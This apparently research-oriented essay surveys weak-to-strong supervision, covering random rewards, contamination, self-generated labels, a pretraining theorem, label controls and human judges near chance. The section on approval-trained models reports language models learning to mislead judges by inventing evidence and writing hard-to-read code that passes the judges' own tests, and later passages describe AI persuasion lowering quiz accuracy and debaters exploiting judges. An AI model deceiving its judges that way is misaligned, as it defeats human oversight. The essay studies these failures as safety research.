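The proposed explanation for why random rewards strengthen a common habit is clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes cancel on average. Once the probability has moved more than about 20 percent from its starting value, clipping removes pushes that would move it further away but keeps those that would bring it back.

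*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting bias. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so the effect is balanced. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so only the upward correction applies, and tokens that were already likely become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer increased code reasoning consistently, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

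### Whether the model had seen the test

Wu and colleagues instead suggest that random rewards may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve answers it had memorized in pretraining. When they gave the model only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent, so its pretraining data evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems.

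To test whether the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination or mathematical ability, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the same model on them. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed its performance. They conclude that contamination explains the gains.

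The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Novelty isn't the only difference between long arithmetic and MATH-500, and a habit that helps with word problems may not help with long calculations. The arithmetic rewards also measured how close the answer was instead of only whether it was right.

A later result is hard to explain by memorized training problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), each training prompt was an instruction to solve a mathematics problem followed by random tokens, and coin tosses determined the rewards. After 500 steps, an OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on real problems had risen from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The training contained no real problems whose answers the model could retrieve, although this alone doesn't rule out contamination of the test.

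Gupta and Joshi describe the question as open. Besides clipping and contamination, they list a third explanation, that a strong model can improve under random rewards even though the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. All three explanations attribute the gains to what the model had learned before this training.

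### Labels that the student writes for itself

If a student already knows the concept, it may not need a supervisor's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model write its own labels, then finetune it on them. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set is

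α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search works as follows:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, with the other labeled examples in the prompt.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that are both marked "true".
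4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Otherwise keep it only with some probability, which falls during the search, then return to step 2.

Labels that follow one familiar concept score well. If the model assigns 90 percent probability to each of 100 labels, their log probabilities add up to about −10.5, compared with −69.3 if it assigns 50 percent to each. The names of the labels matter too. Reversing every label would leave the set equally regular but lower its score, because the model assigns a higher probability to "true" for true statements.

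The table compares finetuning on ICM's labels with finetuning on outside labels. The numbers are accuracies in percent on yes-or-no tasks with Llama 3.1 models.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 78.1 (correct) | 77.0 |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0 (correct) | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 (correct) | 79.7 |

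On the first three tasks, the same pretrained models often did no better than guessing when prompted without examples. A low zero-shot score therefore doesn't prove that a student lacks the concept.

In the last task, five human supervisors labeled 48 training pairs with 53.8 percent accuracy, which is close to chance. Measured in effective clean labels, the 48 labels together were equivalent to about 0.3 of a correct label. Prompting the model with these labels did much worse than ICM.

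Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models simply tolerated wrong labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels, then used each set in prompts. ICM's labels always worked substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely.

ICM fails when the concept is not salient to the model, meaning that the model wouldn't think of it from the inputs and task description. In one test, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions only asked which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Weak labels could teach the student this rule, as long as it can represent it. Suppose the student's prior odds against the sun rule were a million to one, and the sun rule and a competing rule differed on half of the pairs.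 About 35,000 labels with 51 percent accuracy and random errors would typically make the odds even.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Without the check for contradictions, the search on chatbot replies almost always ended with the same label on every example. They couldn't inspect Llama's training data to rule out contamination. They also expect people will still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

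*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, such as debate between models. It treats the pretrained model as a prior. Under that prior, the most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description. The guarantee is better when the prior is closer to the process that generates the data. The paper calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised because the search uses no labels but the pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of human text.

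### A theorem about pretraining

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to show that a student can't beat its supervisor without pretraining. In their mathematical model, an input is a list of d numbers. Applying a fixed curve to a weighted sum of these numbers gives the correct answer, and the weights form the true direction. The supervisor and student use the same curve, but each has its own direction. The curve has no overall linear or quadratic trend, which makes the true direction hard to find.

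When d is large, a random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true one. In a million dimensions, their overlap is typically about 0.001, where 1 means they coincide. For curves of this kind, the average pull towards the true direction shrinks at least as fast as the square of the overlap, to about a millionth, and the noise from individual examples overwhelms it. A lemma adapted from earlier work shows that if the number of labels grows only in proportion to d, a student that starts from a random direction makes no progress in the limit of large d, even when the labels are correct.

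Principal component analysis of unlabeled inputs stands in for pretraining and gives the student its starting direction. The theorem assumes that this direction is detectable and close enough to the true one for the student to start with an overlap of at least τ. The weak labels first determine whether to use this direction or its opposite, then supervise further training.

Inside the region, the average update pulls the student towards the truth with strength μ, while the teacher's errors distort it by at most φ. After T training steps, the expected squared distance from the truth is at most

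c(2 − 2τ) + (1 − c)(s + 2φ²/μ²),

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here c = (1 − aμ/d)^T, where a sets the step size, and s comes from the noise in individual examples. At first c is 1, and the bound equals the squared distance at the edge of the region. As training continues, c shrinks and the bound moves towards a floor that depends on the teacher. If φ is a tenth of μ and s is negligible, the floor is 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. The student is sure to end up closer to the truth than its teacher only if the teacher's own distance is larger than the bound.

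The guaranteed region is small, with a radius of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three common curves, although simulations suggest that it can extend to about 50 degrees. The theorem also requires φ to be less than about 0.71μ, which a teacher near chance would probably violate. For the curve z³ − 3z, a teacher whose direction is unrelated to the truth has a φ of at least 2μ, though this curve is only an illustration because the theorem requires bounded slopes. The result therefore explains how pretraining helps when the teacher is moderately good, but not when it is only 51 percent accurate.

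Yao and colleagues then tested students from different stages of pretraining, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each student was a linear classifier on the checkpoint's frozen features. Models from the same families with about a billion parameters supplied the weak labels, which identified the more helpful or harmless chatbot replies. The earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. Later ones did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off.

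Success also correlated strongly with how well a linear classifier could extract the concept from the same features. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in success (R² ≈ 0.90). The correlation is unsurprising because the student was itself a linear classifier on those features, but it supports the view that weak labels work best when pretraining has already made the concept easy to extract.

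Some tasks don't require pretraining. The paper cites theories in which students beat their teachers without it, and the network that learned MNIST from labels with 10.9 percent accuracy had no pretraining. The errors in those labels were random, and the large number of labels compensated for the lack of pretraining.

### Three controls

To find out what a near-chance supervisor contributed, a developer can compare its student with three controls.

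The zero-shot baseline is the student's accuracy when prompted without any training on the task. It matters because some of Burns and colleagues' chess students ended up below it. But the baseline depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt with irrelevant text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues likewise found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model to the level it had already reached without the chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few examples.

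The random-label control replaces the supervisor's labels with coin tosses and keeps the inputs, the number of steps and the answer format the same, so it measures improvement that doesn't depend on the supervisor's knowledge. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind. If the supervisor labels more inputs "yes" than "no", shuffling its labels among the inputs is better than tossing a fair coin, because shuffling preserves the proportions.

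The third control reverses every label, which turns 51 percent accuracy into 49. If the labels determine which concept the student learns, it should now learn the opposite concept. If its accuracy hardly changes, its prior outweighs the labels. The table gives invented accuracies for three students that all reach 80 percent with the supervisor's original labels.

| What explains the result | Zero-shot | Supervisor's labels | Random labels | Reversed labels |
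|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student could already do the task | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Training made existing knowledge usable | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The labels identified the concept | 60% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

The supervisor contributed information only in the last row. In the second row, a comparison with only the zero-shot baseline would make the supervisor appear responsible for a 20-point gain, but labels assigned by coin toss produce the same gain.

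The controls need repeated runs and large test sets. With 1,000 test questions and accuracies around 80 percent, the standard error of the difference between two students is nearly 2 points, before counting variation between training runs. The random-label runs especially need several repetitions, because chance can push a student towards or away from the right concept.

### When another concept fits the labels better

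A strong prior also makes it easier for the student to learn an unintended concept. Wen and colleagues cite an argument by Farquhar and colleagues that methods based on consistency alone often fail to find what a model knows, because many other prominent features are just as consistent. ICM adds mutual predictability to address this, but labels can be mutually predictable and still follow the wrong concept.

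A student can learn the wrong concept from weak labels even if its pretraining favours the right one. For example, a supervisor might be asked to choose the more accurate of two answers but be slightly more influenced by length. Suppose its labels pick the more accurate answer 51 percent of the time and the longer answer 55 percent of the time, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in half of the pairs. The student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of accuracy and treats every label as 51 percent reliable. On average, length matches four more labels per 100 than accuracy does, so the odds are typically even after about 4,300 labels. Further labels make the student increasingly sure of the wrong concept.

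A supervisor that follows a fixed rule can mislead the student with even fewer labels if the student can predict its answers. Those predicted answers match every label, while the truth matches only 51 percent. With the same prior and assumed reliability, the two explanations become equally likely after about 350 labels.

The three controls would not reveal this mistake unless the developer measured the student's accuracy against correct answers. The student would agree with the supervisor more than expected, and reversing the labels would change its answers, as it should when the labels determine the concept. A few verified labels on pairs where the longer answer is less accurate would show which concept the student had learned.

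## People judging work beyond their competence

A developer can check which concept a student has learned only if someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. Burns and colleagues worried about work that nobody could judge well. No experiment can directly measure how accurately people would judge such work, because researchers would need to know the correct answers to score the judgments. Instead, researchers take questions whose answers others already know and give them to people who lack expertise or time.

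### How close to chance people are

The best-known figures come from GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2024. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34 percent right, despite unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing would give 25 percent. Experts in the relevant field got 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding questions they later recognized as flawed.

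The non-experts scored 9 percentage points above chance. If their errors were random and fell evenly on the three wrong options, each wrong option would get 22 percent of the answers, and about 70 answers would carry as much information as one clean label. They would then be as informative as a yes-or-no supervisor with 56 percent accuracy. The Diamond subset of 198 questions is unsuitable for this estimate because Rein and colleagues kept only questions that most non-experts got wrong.

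Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a smaller margin over chance. They gave 192 people two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Without help, people were right 55 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 51 to 58), 5 points above chance. But ten other people, who could spend about 20 minutes researching each question online, reached 73 percent on similar questions, with individual scores from 50 to 90 percent. People's margin over chance therefore depends heavily on their time and tools as well as their expertise.

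### Models that learn to win approval

Nobody was trying to mislead the judges in these tests, but training a model on human approval can teach it to mislead people even when the developer doesn't intend it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the student then learns to earn high predicted ratings.

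The first task was to answer two-option questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer. Thirty-five judges, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They could consult the passage but didn't have time to read it all. The second task was to write programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

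Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with three rewards. For the reading task, one reward imitated people's judgements on that task, and another imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives percentages before and after training.

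| Task and reward | Judges' accuracy | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 57.1 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | 59.2 → 51.8 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 68.7 → 54.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, but people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The judges' accuracy fell from 57–69% to 42–54%.

For the task-specific reading reward, the judges' J was probably negative after training. If half the model's answers were right, the judges' 41.5 percent accuracy gives a J of −0.17. Assuming judges approved 65.1 percent of all wrong answers, J could be positive only if fewer than about 22 percent of the model's answers were right, which is unlikely with only two options.

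After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. The judges still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before training, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models misled people much less. The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, so the results may not apply to people who can investigate for hours.

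### How J can change sign

As with an automatic checker, a human judge's J can change as the student trains. Suppose a judge approves 50 percent of right answers, 44 percent of crude wrong answers and 64 percent of polished wrong ones. At first, a fifth of the wrong answers are polished. The judge therefore approves

0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 48 percent

of the wrong answers, and J is +0.02. But polished wrong answers earn the most approval, so training makes them more common. Once they are 30 percent of the wrong answers, J is zero. If they replace all the crude ones, J is −0.14, and further training on this judge's approval favours wrong answers over right ones.

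The judge has applied the same standards throughout. With a better judge who approves 90 percent of right answers, the same shift would lower J only from 0.42 to 0.26. A judge near chance starts with J close to zero, so even a small shift could eliminate it. J would not have to fall if training also made right answers more convincing, so the outcome depends on whether right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones.

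### AI persuasion

Recent models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale before and after an online chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses.

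Coaching with the AI that had beaten them reduced the debaters' disadvantage to 4.1 points. The disadvantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and keep its messages as short as the debaters'. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

The policy experiments don't show whether AI makes people less accurate, because policies have no answer key. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a two-option quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People who took the quiz alone were 70.2 percent accurate, 20 points above chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised this to 82.4 percent when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1 percent when it argued for wrong ones. The average of the two is 68.8 percent, so people were slightly less accurate with an adviser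 that argued for right and wrong answers equally often than with no adviser.

People learned to follow Claude's advice less often as the quiz went on, especially when the advice was wrong. After they had confidently rejected a wrong answer, the share of advice they followed fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. But people can learn this only if they notice some of the errors, which is harder when the work is beyond their competence.

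### What assistance adds

AI can also help people judge through debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers so that each can expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. About half of the 507 participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

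Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and is wrong half the time, accuracy stayed near chance, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. These percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final difference of 8.8 points has a standard error of nearly 8. The debate group's final accuracy is also compatible with chance. The clearest evidence of a benefit is that the debate judges improved on their own earlier answers, although they had started unusually low.

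Combining small groups' answers in a weighted vote gave 65.3 percent accuracy after the debate. Across the debate and deliberation groups, judges were right 61.3 percent of the time after a debate, but 75 percent of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6 percent of judgements were this confident, but if the errors were random flips, those judgements would still be worth about a third more than the whole set.

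*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. When a single consultant disagreed with a judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent.

Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic comparison, in which the AI gave its own best answer and was right 75 percent of the time. People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent after they talked to it, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading arguments for both sides didn't improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the AI was wrong. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer and then did about 20 minutes of research. They reached 74 percent, or 73 percent if the AI also suggested what to check, which was no better than the ten people who researched without AI. On average, research made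 them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

High accuracy can be misleading here if the assistant is also the student. A judge who always accepted this AI's answers would produce labels with 75 percent accuracy, but the labels would teach the AI nothing because J would be zero. Based on the first study's totals, people ended up agreeing with about 82 percent of the AI's right answers and 62 percent of its wrong ones, so J was about 0.2. Unaided judges would have a J of 0.1 if they were 55 percent accurate both on questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong. So the conversation added some information, but much less than the rise to 71 percent suggests.

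Debate has also had mixed results as a training method. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which it reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of oversight methods by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best at a fixed gap in ability. However, every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

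### Work that people can check

People can judge work beyond their competence well above chance when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Someone who could never factor a 200-digit number can check proposed factors by having a computer multiply them. This check works equally well however the student found the factors, so the student's ability doesn't matter.

Formal proof extends this to much of mathematics. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a series of steps that a small program checks against fixed rules. Confidence and style don't affect the check, so the program almost never accepts an invalid proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on long-standing open problems, and Willison (2026) notes that Lean versions are available in a public repository. Many of the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released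 in October 2026 also came with Lean proofs.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem will pass. This is usually a far smaller task than checking the proof, which people still have to do when the proof is an ordinary written one. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents attempts at ten research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

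People can also split work into parts that they understand. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and a checker misses a wrong step 10 percent of the time and objects to a correct one 1 percent of the time. If the argument passes only when no step draws an objection, a correct argument passes 37 percent of the time (0.99^100) and an argument with one wrong step passes about 4 percent of the time, so J is 0.33. If three independent checkers decide each step by majority vote, the pass rates become 97 and 3 percent, and J rises to 0.94.

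The method depends on people being good at judging the individual steps. If checkers are right only 51 percent of the time on each step, almost no argument would pass, correct or not. In debate, an opponent can point to the step it considers wrong, so the judge has to examine only that one. This fails if the mistake is spread across the argument in a way neither debater can pin down.

Checking work isn't always easier than producing it. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even when they could write correct ones.

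### Tasks without a reliable check

Some important work has no formal proof and can't be judged part by part. Whether a research plan is good, for example, may depend on how its parts fit together and on results that are years away. Expertise may not help much with such work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that experts become reliable in fields with real patterns and regular feedback, and that expertise tends to fail without them, as in long-range political prediction.

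In a small trial reported in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated medical research plans written by two AI systems. The usual measure of agreement between raters was negative, and experts' scores for the same plan differed by more than the two systems' average scores did. Their ratings therefore couldn't serve as reliable labels, but this doesn't show that the experts were guessing, since the rating scale could have been poor or the plans similar in quality.

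Even factual claims can be hard to label. *NewsBench* (2026) had a senior fact-checker review more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60 percent of these cases, the AI was right to object or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

Supporters of the near-chance view can reply that work such as a research plan gets harder to judge as the student becomes more capable. Formal proof lets people check a better mathematician's work as easily as a worse one's, but a person reading a research plan has no comparable tool. The measured accuracies of 55 to 75 percent come from questions that experts had already answered, so they don't set a minimum for accuracy on questions that no expert can answer.

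### Shared mistakes

People's errors resemble those of the fixed-rule supervisor more than coin tosses. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between two judges' ratings was 0.63, while the correlation between a judge's rating and the truth was 0.49. If judges had nothing in common except the truth, their ratings would have a correlation of only 0.49², or 0.24. After removing the part that the truth explains, the correlation between two judges is still

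(0.63 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.51.

By the formula for correlated voters, even an unlimited crowd of such judges would be worth only about two independent ones.

Recchia and colleagues' second study supports the same conclusion. In their statistical model, people's confidence in the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. Some questions misled many people, so asking someone else would often produce the same mistake. False beliefs can also make errors predictable. Carro and colleagues designed their claims so that someone who wrongly believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed would probably get several related questions wrong.

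The strongest evidence that people's errors follow a pattern is that models can learn to exploit them. The reading model learned from a reward based on some people's judgements and then misled different people. It could not have learned to do this if the errors were independent and random. Averaging many judgements removes only the random part of human error, which comes from lapses of attention and lucky guesses.

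### The price of a small edge

Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute reading judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, which averages about $2.25 when accuracy is near chance. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50, before bonuses, for a judgement made with about 20 minutes of research. The table uses these prices to estimate the cost of enough judgements to match 1,000 clean labels, on the optimistic assumption that all errors are random.

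| Accuracy | Judgements needed | Cost at $2.25 each | Cost at $17.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.5 million | $5.6 million | $44 million |
| 52% | 625,000 | $1.4 million | $11 million |
| 55% | 100,000 | $225,000 | $1.75 million |
| 73% | 4,700 | $11,000 | $83,000 |

At 51 percent accuracy, even three-minute judgements would take 125,000 hours of work. A large AI company could afford this, but it would usually do better to improve the judgements first. If 20 minutes of research per judgement raises accuracy from 51 to 73 percent, the total cost falls from $5.6 million to $83,000, although each judgement costs almost eight times as much.

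The developer would also need to confirm that people judge the work better than chance. If they are right 51 percent of the time, this takes about 10,000 judgements on questions with known answers. Those questions would have to be typical of the work that nobody can check, and the developer cannot confirm that they are.

These prices are too low because people share many of their errors. If the student can learn the pattern in those errors, spending more makes it reproduce them more accurately.
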